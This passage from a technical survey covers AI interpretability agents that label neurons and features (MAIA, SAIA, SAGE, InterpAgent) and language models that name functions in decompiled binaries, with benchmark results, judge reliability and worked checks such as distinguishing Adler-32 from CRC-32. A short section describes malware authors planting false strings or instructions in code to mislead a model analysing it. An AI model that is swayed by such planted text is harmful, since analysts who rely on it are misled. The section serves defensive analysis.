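| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

The published version uses a better image generator, DALL-E 3, and MAIA again outperforms MILAN on all three networks. It describes MAIA as often on par with the experts, and activations on unrelated images as comparable across methods.

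Nearly all of MAIA's average lead over MILAN on ResNet-152 comes from the last group of layers, where MAIA scored 7.10 and MILAN 5.41. In the group before that, both scored 1.28, so running experiments gave MAIA no advantage over a captioner there. The experts scored 2.59 in that group, but they labelled only about six neurons, so the size of their lead is uncertain.

The researchers also built artificial neurons with known rules to serve as ground truth. A neuron with the rule "tail" passed each image to an object detector, which searched for a tail and returned a score. Some neurons responded to either of two things, such as a dog or a horse. Others responded to one thing only if another was present, such as a ball only if a hand was also in the picture. Paid judges saw the true rule and two competing labels, and chose the label that matched the rule better.

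| Comparison | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA or MILAN | 73% |
| Human expert or MILAN | 83% |
| MAIA or human expert | 53% |

MAIA and the experts were almost tied when judges compared their labels directly, although the experts beat MILAN by a wider margin than MAIA did. The experts again labelled only a quarter of the neurons, which may explain some of the difference. The judges chose only which label was closer to the rule, and both labels could be wrong.

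Artificial neurons are probably easier to label than real ones. Each follows a rule already stated in words, and the researchers checked by hand that the detector could find every concept. Real neurons may respond to features the detector cannot imitate, such as edges or the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flower petals share with bicycle tyres.

The researchers also tested whether MAIA's judgements were useful. They trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background, such as snow or a beach. They then gave MAIA 50 of the classifier's neurons and asked which responded to a single breed in any setting. MAIA chose 22. A new classifier that used only those 22 was right on 83.7% of test images with the backgrounds switched, compared with 73.1% for the original. A standard statistical method that also chose 22 neurons from the same pictures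 reached 75.7%, so MAIA's experiments had revealed something about the neurons that the statistics of those pictures did not.

### Where MAIA goes wrong

MIT CSAIL reports that MAIA sometimes shows confirmation bias, wrongly confirming its first hypothesis, and sometimes draws conclusions from very little evidence. In one case, MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any dataset image had, then wrote a label specific to that picture without testing anything more general.

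MAIA's instructions may encourage this. They tell the agent to update its hypotheses only if an image produces a higher activation than earlier experiments did. This rule gives the agent no reason to revise a hypothesis when an image that should activate the neuron doesn't, even though that result is evidence against the hypothesis.

The image tools cause other mistakes. InstructPix2Pix has trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and Stable Diffusion often gives a property to the wrong object. If MAIA doesn't notice, it attributes the measured activation to something that isn't in the picture. MAIA's labels improved with better tools. On a sample of the CLIP neurons, images that fit its labels averaged an activation of 2.34 when MAIA could use only dataset images, and 4.34 when it had DALL-E 3.

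MAIA changes the input and measures the neuron's activation, so its labels describe what activates a neuron. It doesn't change the neuron itself, which leaves the neuron's effect on the network's output untested. Atkinson and Feucht apply an earlier criticism to MAIA, that a good explanation has to do more than predict activations.

### Testing the conclusion before accepting it

MAIA stops when the model is confident. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) replaces this stopping rule with a measurement. Its agent, SAIA, labels a different kind of component, the output of a whole classifier for one concept. It looks for attributes that the classifier relies on besides the object itself, such as flowers when recognizing vases.

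SAIA starts much as MAIA does, using tools to find, generate and edit images. After SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate model writes prompts for ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All twenty show the object being recognised, but only the first ten should have the attribute named in the conclusion. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA receives the images and scores and starts a new round of experiments. In one run, it first concluded that a classifier relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. The highest scores came from pictures of a child playing with the bear, so SAIA revised its hypothesis.

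The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers that each combine an object detector with a built-in dependence, such as recognising birds more readily on a beach. SAIA predicted the classifiers' scores better than either a one-shot method in the style of MILAN or an agent in the style of MAIA. It also beat the best label from ten separate MAIA-style runs, so its advantage does not come only from having more attempts.

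However, SAIA keeps working until it passes a test very similar to the prediction score, so it should do well on that score. As a more independent check, the researchers asked GPT-4 which of two labels was closer to the known dependence. GPT-4 preferred SAIA's label to each alternative about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The gain was clearer for classifiers that depended on two attributes, though there were only ten of them. Five required both attributes, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both in four of these, and the MAIA-style agent in none. For the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one case. An agent that finds one sufficient attribute can pass its own test without looking for the other.

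SAIA detected the problem in 80% of trials in which the researchers sabotaged half of its image requests. It also found dependences in widely used models, which Li and colleagues checked on real photographs. YOLOv8, an object detector, gave pedestrians an average score of 0.49 with a crosswalk, the attribute SAIA had identified, and 0.07 without one. For CLIP's recognition of teachers in classrooms, the difference was 0.05 on generated images but 0.02 on real ones. A label from an experiment with generated images can therefore have the right direction but exaggerate the size of the effect.

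Ten rounds cost about $3 and take 10 to 20 minutes each. Most runs stop after two to four rounds. Running the agent is affordable for a few important classes of a classifier but not for every feature in a large autoencoder.

### Several hypotheses about a language-model feature

Text is easier to experiment on than images, because the agent can write a sentence directly and does not depend on an image generator. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, used this to label features of language models. SAGE gives separate jobs to several copies of GPT-5. One copy reads the ten texts that activate a feature most and writes several explicit hypotheses, at least one of them about what should not activate the feature. The copies then write test sentences, examine the activations and decide what to do with each hypothesis:

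- accept it, if the sentences activate the feature as predicted
- reject it, if repeated tests fail
- refine it, if the results fit only partly
- keep it but try a different sentence, if a result contradicts it and the reason is unclear

SAGE stops when it has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or reached a turn limit. If it accepts several hypotheses that don't overlap, the final label lists several meanings.

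One example is a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B model that Neuronpedia labelled as English negative contractions with "n't". If that label were right, "won't" and "don't" should both activate the feature, but when SAGE tested them, the activation was zero. The final label restricts the feature to the ending of "can't". The original label was a reasonable summary of its examples, but it was too broad, and more examples of "can't" would not have revealed the mistake.

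SAGE also tests for inputs that a feature does not respond to. Neuronpedia's label for a feature in Gemma 2 2B mentioned multithreading and locks, which programs use to keep two tasks from changing the same data at once. SAGE confirmed this label with code in several programming languages, then tried a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door. The feature did not respond, and SAGE noted in the new label that ordinary uses of "lock" have no effect.

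Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-shot method on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They used two scores. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the label alone that activate the feature to at least half of its highest known value. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between real activations and those that a model predicts from the label. Averaged over the twelve layers, the results were:

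| Score | One-shot | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Predictive accuracy | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The large gain in generative accuracy may overstate how much SAGE improves labels, because SAGE writes sentences and checks whether they activate the feature, which is also how the score is computed. The score also favours narrow labels. A label that names one dependable trigger makes it easy to write sentences that activate the feature, even if it omits other triggers. Predictive accuracy also covers texts that the label's author did not choose, and the gain there is much smaller, with none in one layer of Qwen3-4B.

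A label can also be too precise to use easily. One of SAGE's labels describes a feature for word pieces that end in "m" and ranks combinations such as "UM", "OM" and "AM" by strength. It may well be accurate, but few people would find it with a search or understand it at a glance. It would be easier to use as a short label with the details in a separate description, which is the format MAIA produces.

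The SAGE paper reports token use but not dollar cost. A turn used about 26,500 tokens with ten starting hypotheses. The paper calls ten the default, although its main set-up specifies four.

### Rival hypotheses and matched controls

A test sentence can activate a feature for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. An informal French sentence about computers, for example, might activate it because of the language, the topic or the tone. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) therefore uses matched controls. For each hypothesis, its agent, InterpAgent, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not. InterpAgent keeps rival hypotheses and ranks them by seven measures. Some use the activations directly, while others, such as detection and fuzzing scores, rely on a language model's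 judgement of how well the hypothesis fits the texts.

InterpAgent examines the weakest scores, writes revised hypotheses and repeats the test, usually for four or five rounds. It can stop early if the top hypothesis stays the same and new controls reveal no new exceptions. If two hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, it flags the feature as having several meanings and reports both.

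A French feature in Gemma 2 2B shows why the controls are useful. The one-shot label was about knowledge and understanding, particularly of technology, and texts written to fit it activated the feature no more than their controls did. The best revision was about informal French in discussions of technology, and texts written to fit it activated the feature 2.5 standard deviations more than their controls did.

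The same example shows how noisy a test with 24 texts can be. Two later revisions described the feature in almost the same words, as informal French about technology. One scored 1.39 standard deviations and the other -0.72, which means that its control texts activated the feature more than the texts meant to fit the label. With labels this similar, the difference must come mostly from the choice of texts. Testing the leading hypotheses on the same texts would reduce this noise.

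The flag for several meanings has a related weakness. InterpAgent flagged a feature with two leading hypotheses, one that it responded to code and equations and the other that it responded to terms from medical research. Texts about code produced a difference of 13 standard deviations, while the medical texts produced a difference of about one, which was not statistically significant. The two hypotheses still ranked close together overall, partly because the language model's judgements favoured the medical label. A reader who sees this flag should check the activations before concluding that the feature has two meanings.

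Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined label came first for most features:

| Model that writes the labels | Features | One-shot label first | A refined label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 37% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 21% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 17% | 83% |

These figures do not show that refinement works. Each comparison set a single one-shot label against up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined label would still win 80% of the time. Refined labels from Gemini and Claude won almost exactly that often, and with GPT-4o mini the one-shot label won nearly twice as often as chance would predict. A fairer test would compare the one-shot label with only the final refined label. The paper's breakdown by round makes a rough version of this test possible for Gemini. In one of the two layers, the one-shot label came first for 20.5%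 of features and the fourth-round label for 20%. In the other, the figures were 21% and 13%.

Labelling a feature with an agent costs little. With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent needed 13 model calls, about three minutes and $0.006 per feature, while the one-shot method needed one call, seven seconds and $0.0002. Labelling an autoencoder with 262,144 features would cost about $1,600 with the agent and $50 with the one-shot method. The paper estimates that the agent would cost $0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4, or more than $30,000 for the same autoencoder. The actual cost may be higher, since the paper's estimate for GPT-4o mini is only a third of the cost it measured. It makes sense to label every feature with a one-shot method first, then use an agent for the features that someone intends to rely on.

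InterpAgent has two abilities that MAIA lacked. The first is finding features that separate groups of texts, such as Spanish text and text in other languages. In a small network trained on Python code, it found two of the four neurons that researchers had previously identified by hand. It took less than two minutes, compared with about a day for the manual work. It missed a neuron that responds to both kinds of quotation mark because it was looking for neurons that distinguish between them.

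The agent can also intervene on the network. After InterpAgent labelled one feature as Spanish language and culture, the researchers increased the feature's activation while Gemma completed the sentence "Hello, my name is". The name in the completion changed from Michael to Carlos, and the university changed from the University of Iowa to one in Costa Rica. This supports a claim about what the feature does, which measurements on inputs alone cannot do. However, the test is optional and by default doesn't affect how labels are ranked.

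Newer models have since overtaken all the ones used to produce these results. A stronger model would probably write better hypotheses and notice more failed images, but the experiments would still need controls, and a test on 24 texts would still give an imprecise measurement.

### How the two kinds of annotator compare

An interpretability agent and a language model connected to Ghidra both work in a loop of tool calls, but they can gather different evidence and produce different outputs.

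| | Bridge in Ghidra | Interpretability agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Pseudocode, strings and cross-references | Top-activating images or texts, and activations on any input |
| What it can run | Queries to Ghidra and, with some bridges, single functions in an emulator | The whole network on inputs that it writes or edits, sometimes with an activation changed |
| What it writes | Names, comments and types in the analysis database | A description and a short label, stored outside the network |
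| When it stops | When the model considers the request complete, or a script finds no unnamed functions | When the model is confident, its predictions match the measurements, or it reaches a limit on rounds |
| What evidence remains | The annotations, any checks recorded in comments, and the tool calls if the client saves them | A log of inputs and activations, sometimes with the rejected hypotheses |

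The difference in the second row is shrinking, because some bridges now let the agent emulate a function or control a debugger. Such an agent can test a function much as MAIA tests a neuron. Unlike MAIA, it can also read the function's instructions to find out which inputs are worth trying.

Bridges still lack a procedure that requires the model to test a name. A server accepts a call to `rename` whether or not the model has checked the name, whereas SAIA must compare predictions with measurements before it can return its first conclusion. An analyst can get closer to SAIA's procedure with a prompt or script that asks the model for a rival explanation, an input that distinguishes the two explanations, and a comment recording the result. This would be excessive for a function that copies text, but worthwhile for a decryption routine or a checksum.

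In a binary, a wrong function name can mislead an agent about the function's callers. MAIA and SAGE study each component separately, so a wrong label for one neuron does not affect the labels of others. InterpAgent can start from an existing label, which saves work but can carry a mistake over into the new label.

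## Checking a machine-written function name

A bridge writes whatever name the model sends, so the name needs a separate check. Researchers check names in bulk by having a model name the functions in stripped copies of programs built from known source, then comparing its names with the programmer's. Shimane and colleagues found that 89 of the 116 machine-learning studies they examined in detail rely on this kind of matching against a reference. An analyst who doesn't have the source has to check names in other ways.

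### Scoring a name by its words

The strictest test counts a name as right only if it matches the original exactly. This is too harsh, because programmers rarely agree with each other. Won, Ma and Jin (2026), in *REBENCH*, cite a finding by Feitelson and colleagues that two developers choose the same name for the same function only 6.9% of the time. Many researchers therefore give partial credit for shared words. They split both names into words and compute three numbers:

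```
precision = shared words / words in the guess
recall    = shared words / words in the true name
F1        = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose the true name is `read_http_request_header` and the model outputs `parse_http_header`. The names share "http" and "header", which are two of the three words in the output and two of the four in the true name, so F1 is 0.57.

| True name | Guess | Precision | Recall | F1 |
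|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_http_request_header` | `parse_http_header` | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.57 |
| `is_not_valid` | `is_valid` | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| `mat_multiply` | `matrix_multiplication` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guess `is_valid` gets the highest score but reverses the meaning, so an analyst who trusted it would read every check in the program backwards. In tests by Koller and Schmidt, a model gave the correct guess `matrix_multiplication`, which scores zero.

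A list of synonyms removes some of the unfair zero scores. Won and colleagues use one built for code and illustrate it with the true name `extract_trim_name` and the guess `get_file_name`. They accept "get" as a synonym of "extract", match "name" exactly, and report an F1 of 0.8. This score penalizes the guess for omitting "trim" but not for wrongly including "file". Penalizing both errors gives 0.67. A synonym list doesn't help when a guess omits "not", because the omission still counts as only one missing word out of three.

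Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. According to Won and colleagues, a naming tool called AsmDepictor reached an F1 of 0.715 in its original evaluation and 0.05 in a later comparison on other data. Duplicate functions are one possible cause, since open-source projects share a lot of code and a function from the training data can reappear in the test data. Won and colleagues remove duplicates by comparing code rather than names, because different functions can have the same name.

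### Expert ratings and language-model judges

Shang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Matching*, measured how well word overlap substitutes for the judgement of someone who understands the code. Eight models named functions from 51 GNU projects, compiled for six processor architectures at four levels of optimisation. Three of the paper's authors, all experienced reverse engineers, rated 411 of the names from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. They could consult the source code, and their ratings agreed well with each other. The average rating was only 2.42, where 2 means obvious errors and 3 means partly correct.

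The researchers then asked nine language models to rate the same names. The models received the pseudocode and the proposed name but not the original name, so the method also works on a program whose source code is missing.

| Method | Needs the original name | Rank correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1 | Yes | 0.55 |
| Overlap of short letter sequences (ChrF++) | Yes | 0.60 |
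| Language-model judges, average of nine | No | 0.71 |
| Best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 0.79 |

The judges' correlations are slightly inflated because the paper reports each model with the prompt and settings that worked best for it. The judges still clearly beat word overlap, and they are cheap, with Gemini rating all 411 names for about 36 cents.

A judge that ranks names well can still be bad at rejecting wrong ones. For 70 of the 411 names, the judges' average score differed from the experts' by at least two points. Shang and colleagues examined 100 such disagreements across names, summaries and rewritten code. In 34 of them the pseudocode had no strings or calls to outside functions that would show its purpose, and in 14 the judge lacked the surrounding code. In another 12 the judge rewarded a well-written answer that the code did not support.

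For outputs that the experts rated 1 or 2, the judges' scores were above 3 in 47% of cases. The share rose to 59% for 100 of those outputs that read especially smoothly, mostly because of function names. The paper calls this bias slight and manageable. That is fair for comparing two naming tools over thousands of functions, because both tools benefit from the same leniency, but an analyst deciding whether to accept one name needs a stricter test.

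Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, found a related problem with the size of judges' scores. A language-model judge and one human rater scored 20 functions, each as raw Ghidra output and as a version that a model had rewritten with better names and comments. Both usually preferred the rewritten version, but the judge's average usefulness score rose 2.8 times as much as the human's, from 1.30 to 4.75 compared with 3.00 to 4.25. The human rater had no reverse-engineering experience, so their scores are not a firm standard either.

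### Seven models on the same functions

Scoring a name for a piece of machine code requires knowing which source function the code came from. Most evaluations don't address this problem, and Koller and Schmidt built their July 2026 benchmark, REFORGE, around it. REFORGE uses two independent sources to match machine code to source functions. The DWARF debugging information gives each function's name, address range and place in the source, and a parser reads the source and lists every function in it. Line markers from the compiler connect the two lists.

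Ghidra then decompiles the stripped copy, and the program matches the decompiled functions to the list by address. A function counts as high-confidence only if it passes eight checks, including that it has exactly one candidate in the source, that its address range overlaps almost completely with the debugging record, and that Ghidra reports no fatal problem. REFORGE keeps functions that fail and records why. The share that passed fell from 87% without optimisation to 66% at the highest level, so a benchmark that skips these checks may compare some names with the wrong originals.

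The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 Coder and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model received a function's pseudocode, its call relationships, a summary of its control flow and information about its local variables, and returned three names in order of preference. Over 4,837 answers, the models' average F1 for the first name ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and between 1.9% and 7.1% of first names matched the original exactly. In more than half of the answers, the first name shared no word with the original.

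Many of the answers that scored zero might have been good names that used different words, so Koller and Schmidt scored all the answers again with a model that measures similarity of meaning. About one in seven of the zero-scoring answers turned out to be apt, or roughly 8% of all answers. By this measure, the rest were no closer in meaning to the original names than randomly paired names are to each other. Word overlap therefore underestimates the models, but not by enough to make these results good.

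The researchers wrote the test programs themselves, used one compiler and one type of processor, and tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model can do on real software. The models' agreement about which functions are hard is more likely to hold for newer models, because it suggests that the pseudocode often lacks the information needed for a good name, whichever model reads it.

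The three-name lists support this. For 14% to 27% of functions, one of the other two names was closer to the original than the first. The models' stated confidence didn't help identify the better name, because it always followed their own order of preference. Choosing the name that best matched the words in the function's body made the average result slightly worse, because a typical stripped function contained only two meaningful words. Choosing between plausible names therefore requires information from outside the function.

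### Recall or analysis

A model may also produce the right name from memory, without working out what the code does, and checking for an exact match can't distinguish the two cases. Textbook functions such as binary search appear many times in training data, so a model can recognise the structure of one and supply the usual names.

Asjad tried to separate the two in September 2026. The study used 25 textbook functions and 20 new ones, which Asjad wrote for the purpose and kept unpublished so that no model could have memorised them. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote Ghidra's pseudocode with better names, first from the normal text and then from a scrambled version. Scrambling replaces every placeholder with another one chosen at random, separately at each place. This is what it does to a loop in a function that counts vowels, shown here without type casts:

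```
normal:     for (local_c = 0; *(param_1 + local_c) != 0; local_c = local_c + 1)
scrambled:  for (local_10 = 0; *(local_10 + local_10) != 0; cVar1 = FUN_00101169 + 1)
```

A reader can follow `local_c` as it counts through the text in the normal version, but can't track any variable from one place to the next in the scrambled version. If the model works out names by following values through the code, scrambling should make the names much worse. It made almost no difference for the vowel counter, where the model still produced `str`, `vowel_count`, `index` and `current_char`.

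The averages are consistent with this. On the new functions, scrambling changed the gain in naming by 0.001, while the useful range of the scale, from chance to an acceptable synonym, is about 0.2. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the same result on the same inputs. The rewritten names were still better than chance, by 0.07 for Claude and 0.11 for Gemini. The study could have missed an effect of up to about 0.056, more than a quarter of the useful range.

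The experiment could not measure how much of the models' skill comes from recall, and Asjad does not estimate it. The models cannot have remembered the new functions, yet they named the variables in them better than chance. They may have relied on general habits, such as calling a loop counter `index`. They may also have used the operations, the constants and the shape of the loops, which scrambling leaves in place. A variable that goes up by one inside a condition is probably a count, whatever its placeholder. Asjad says that separating these explanations would require another experiment that changes the operations and keeps the names.

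The gain in naming on new functions was 53% of the gain on textbook functions, but this does not show that the remaining 47% came from memory. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant on either planned test. Asjad also wrote the new functions knowing the hypothesis, and may have chosen names that are harder to guess. The names were those of variables and parameters, so the result may not carry over to function names.

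The model's writing scored near the maximum for readability whether or not the input made sense, so an analyst can't take a clear, confident name as evidence that the model interpreted the code correctly.

### Optimisation, inlining and obfuscation

Many studies report lower scores for optimised programs, but part of the decline comes from comparing different functions. Inlining copies short functions into their callers, which removes those functions from the test. Koller and Schmidt therefore compared each function's scores at the lowest and highest optimisation levels. The average change in F1 was between -0.006 and +0.033, depending on the model, and they found no reliable decline. Won and colleagues report that most of their models scored above 0.1 for variable names in unoptimised 64-bit programs and about 0.05 in optimised ones. They did not match variables across optimisation levels,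 so some of that drop may have the same cause.

Inlining also makes a correct name harder to define. If the compiler copies a function that checks a password into the function that handles a login, the combined code does both jobs. The programmer's name, `handle_login`, describes it only loosely. The name `check_password` accurately describes part of the combined code, but it scores zero on word overlap because it shares no words with `handle_login`.

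Optimisation reduces accuracy more when a model rewrites the whole function. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Kohli, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) reviewed 18 methods for recovering source code, leaving out those that only predict function names, and tested eight. They compiled 500 C functions for nine processor architectures at five optimisation settings, with and without symbols, to make 45,000 samples. The share of rewritten functions that behaved like the original fell steadily as the optimisation level rose. Removing the symbols had little effect on this share for the best methods.

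| Method | Gain in readability over Ghidra | Compiles and fits its callers | Behaves like the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 0.05 | 64% | 58% |
| FidelityGPT | 0.42 | 47% | 35% |
| SK2Decompile | 0.33 | 53% | 33% |

Agent4Decompile repairs its output using errors from the compiler and from test runs, which makes the code more accurate but adds clutter. FidelityGPT produces the most readable code, but about a quarter of its functions that compiled and fitted their callers still behaved differently from the original. An analyst who checks a name against rewritten code may therefore be relying on incorrect code. The decompiler's own output is a safer basis, even if it is harder to read.

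When a model tried to recover source code from a compiled program in one pass, between 1% and 13% of the functions behaved correctly for C++, Go, Rust, Fortran and Ada, compared with 47% for C.

Obfuscation deliberately removes clues from code. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether three families of language models, Qwen, OLMo and DeepSeek, could restore the original names in 51 obfuscated Java projects. Three obfuscation programs had replaced the names of classes, methods and fields with meaningless ones. The best set-up recovered 16% of the names exactly. Fields were easiest, at up to 33%. Obfuscating the control flow as well reduced recovery more than encrypting the strings did, and long methods were harder than short ones.

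In one of the easier cases, Qwen restored a method called `g` to its original name, `isReadable`. It also wrote `getResource` where the programmer had written `getURL`, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong. Java programs keep the names of outside libraries even after obfuscation, and the library names in `g` show that it handles a file. A stripped native program usually offers fewer such clues, so these figures don't predict how well a model would name functions in C programs.

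### Checking one name without the source

Suppose an agent has renamed the following function to `update_crc32`. CRC-32 is a common checksum, a number that a program computes from data to detect damage. The function is an invented example that uses a real algorithm.

```
unsigned int sub_401A60(unsigned int a1, const unsigned char *a2, int a3)
{
  unsigned int v3 = a1 & 0xFFFF;
  unsigned int v4 = a1 >> 16;
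  for ( int i = 0; i < a3; ++i )
  {
    v3 = (v3 + a2[i]) % 65521;
    v4 = (v4 + v3) % 65521;
  }
  return (v4 << 16) | v3;
}
```

The name is plausible because the function goes through a block of data one byte at a time and returns a 32-bit number, as a CRC-32 routine does.

The quickest check is to look up unusual constants and strings. This function has no strings, but it does contain 65521, the largest prime below 65,536, which a different checksum, Adler-32, uses as a divisor. A CRC-32 routine normally combines values with XOR and uses either a table of 256 numbers or the constant 0xEDB88320. This function contains none of these, so the name is already doubtful.

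The callers provide separate evidence. If one of them compares the result with four bytes stored at the end of a file, that supports "checksum" but doesn't distinguish Adler-32 from CRC-32. The starting value is more useful because zlib, a widely used compression library that includes both checksums, starts Adler-32 from 1 and CRC-32 from 0. If every caller passes 1 as the first argument, Adler-32 is the better explanation.

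The functions that a function calls can help in the same way, although this one calls none. Kohli and colleagues found that giving a model the called functions or the program's read-only data improved its results by more than 20% where these were available. They were available for only 12% and 20% of the samples respectively, and the researchers call the overall result inconclusive.

A signature match could show immediately whether the name is right. If the program contains an unmodified copy of zlib's routine, IDA's FLIRT may supply the name `adler32`. Finding no match proves little, because the programmer may have written a new version or compiled the library with different settings.

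The most direct test is to run the function on an input for which the two explanations predict different results. An empty block of data is useless, since both algorithms then return the starting value. The text "123456789" is a standard test input for checksums, and Python can compute both answers:

```
import zlib
hex(zlib.adler32(b"123456789"))   # 0x91e01de
hex(zlib.crc32(b"123456789"))     # 0xcbf43926
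```

The analyst runs `sub_401A60` in an emulator on the same nine characters, with a starting value of 1. The function returns 0x091E01DE, which is the Adler-32 result, so the name `update_crc32` is wrong.

A word-overlap score would barely have reflected the mistake. If the original name was `update_adler32`, the wrong name scores 0.5, the same as `update_checksum`, which is vague but true. An analyst who cannot run the function and finds the constant inconclusive should prefer the vague name, because the evidence supports nothing more specific.

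Running the original instructions can also expose errors in the pseudocode. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that takes five numbers and returns the position of the first one that is zero or negative. The decompiler in angr turned it into a tidy chain of conditions but wrongly gave all five numbers a type that cannot be negative. Ghidra's version was correct but awkward to read.

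A model given angr's version could reasonably name the function `find_first_zero`. The name fits the pseudocode, because zero is the only unsigned number that is not greater than zero. Tests with zeros and positive numbers would also support it. An input with -1 in second place refutes it, because the real function stops there, while a search for zeros would continue. Rereading the pseudocode would not have revealed the error, but comparing the output of two decompilers might have.

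### Text planted to mislead a model

All these checks rely on accurate evidence. Besides instructions to the model, a malware author can plant false text, such as an error message that describes a harmless purpose the code does not have.

False text can have a large effect because a stripped function contains so little other text. A typical function in REFORGE has only two meaningful words, so one invented message could easily be the strongest clue. A language-model judge offers little protection, since it is given the same pseudocode as the model that wrote the name, and the same false clue may mislead it.

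Misleading text can be accidental. In the checksum example, a caller might print "CRC mismatch" when the values differ because the programmer used "CRC" loosely for any checksum. The message would support the wrong name just as a planted one would, but it would not change the number the function returns for "123456789".

Evidence is therefore more reliable when it is harder to alter without changing what the program does. An author can rewrite a message without breaking anything. Replacing the 65521 in the loop would produce a different checksum, and the program would no longer accept existing files. An unusual constant that the program never uses in a calculation is no more reliable than a string.

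An analyst can also test how much a name depends on the function's strings, much as Asjad tested how much names depend on variables. The analyst replaces the strings with neutral placeholders and asks the model for a name again in a new conversation. If `update_crc32` becomes `update_checksum`, the `crc32` probably came from the strings, and the analyst should confirm it from the function's behaviour before keeping it.

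## Checking a machine-written feature label

Researchers check a feature's label by treating it as a prediction, because a feature has no readable code or original name to compare the label with. If the label is "days of the week", the feature should be active on "Tuesday" and inactive on "table". If the label also describes the feature's effect on the network's output, strengthening the feature should make the network write about days of the week.

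### Three scores based on activations

Simulation is the oldest of the common scores. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023, together with GPT-4's labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. A model reads the label and a passage but not the real activations, and predicts an activation for every token. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the score as the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p, over all tokens in all passages:

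```
r = Σ (a - mean a)(p - mean p) / sqrt( Σ (a - mean a)² · Σ (p - mean p)² )
```

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In this invented example, two features both have the label "days of the week":

| | We | met | on | Tuesday | and | left | by | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
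| Feature A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Feature B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label scores 0.99 for feature A and 0.65 for feature B, which responds only to "Tuesday". Predicting 10 where the real value is 8 does not lower the score, because correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions.

In detection, a judge, usually a language model, reads the label and a mixture of passages and picks out those it expects to activate the feature. The judge doesn't have to identify which word activates the feature, so a label that describes only the topic of the passages can score well. Fuzzing tests this by marking some tokens in each passage and having the judge decide whether the marked tokens fit the label. If the label is "days of the week", the judge should accept "We met on «Tuesday»" and reject "We «met» on Tuesday".

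Chen summarises the judge's answers with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active examples the judge accepts and the share of inactive examples it rejects. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses AUC, the chance that the judge rates a random active example above a random inactive one. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

### Why a good score can mislead for a rare feature

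Suppose a judge reads 50 passages on which a feature is active and 50 on which it is not. The judge marks 45 of the active passages and 5 of the inactive ones as active. Precision, the share of marked passages that are actually active, is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Recall, the share of active passages that the judge marks, is also 90%.

Half of these passages are active because the researchers chose them that way. In ordinary text the feature might be active on 1 passage in 1,000. With the same rates of hits and false alarms, the result is very different:

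| | Test set | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 100 | 100,000 |
| Passages on which the feature is active | 50 | 100 |
| Hits | 45 | 90 |
| False alarms | 5 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 90% | 0.9% |

If someone used this label to predict where the feature is active, more than 99 in 100 of the passages they picked would be inactive. Precision would reach 50% only if the judge's false-alarm rate fell from 10% to about 0.09%. A test with 50 inactive passages is too small to measure a rate that low, because even if the judge raised no false alarms on them, the true rate could still be about 6%.

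Testing a label on random inactive passages can also fail to show that it is too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's simulation score used ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random passages have only about a 0.5% chance of including one, so the label almost always gets a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

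Having the judge read more passages does not always reveal that a label is incomplete. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after the word "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello", the label "Tom" scores perfectly even though it omits this condition. The paper also compared labels with exact text patterns as ground truth. About half of the labels matched almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

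*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) put 19 evaluation methods into one mathematical framework and tested whether each score drops when a label is too narrow or too broad. Many common scores failed, including those that combine top-activating and random examples, those that measure only recall, and AUC. AUC compares one active example with one inactive example at a time, so it doesn't change with how rare the feature is.

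### Testing a label by changing the feature

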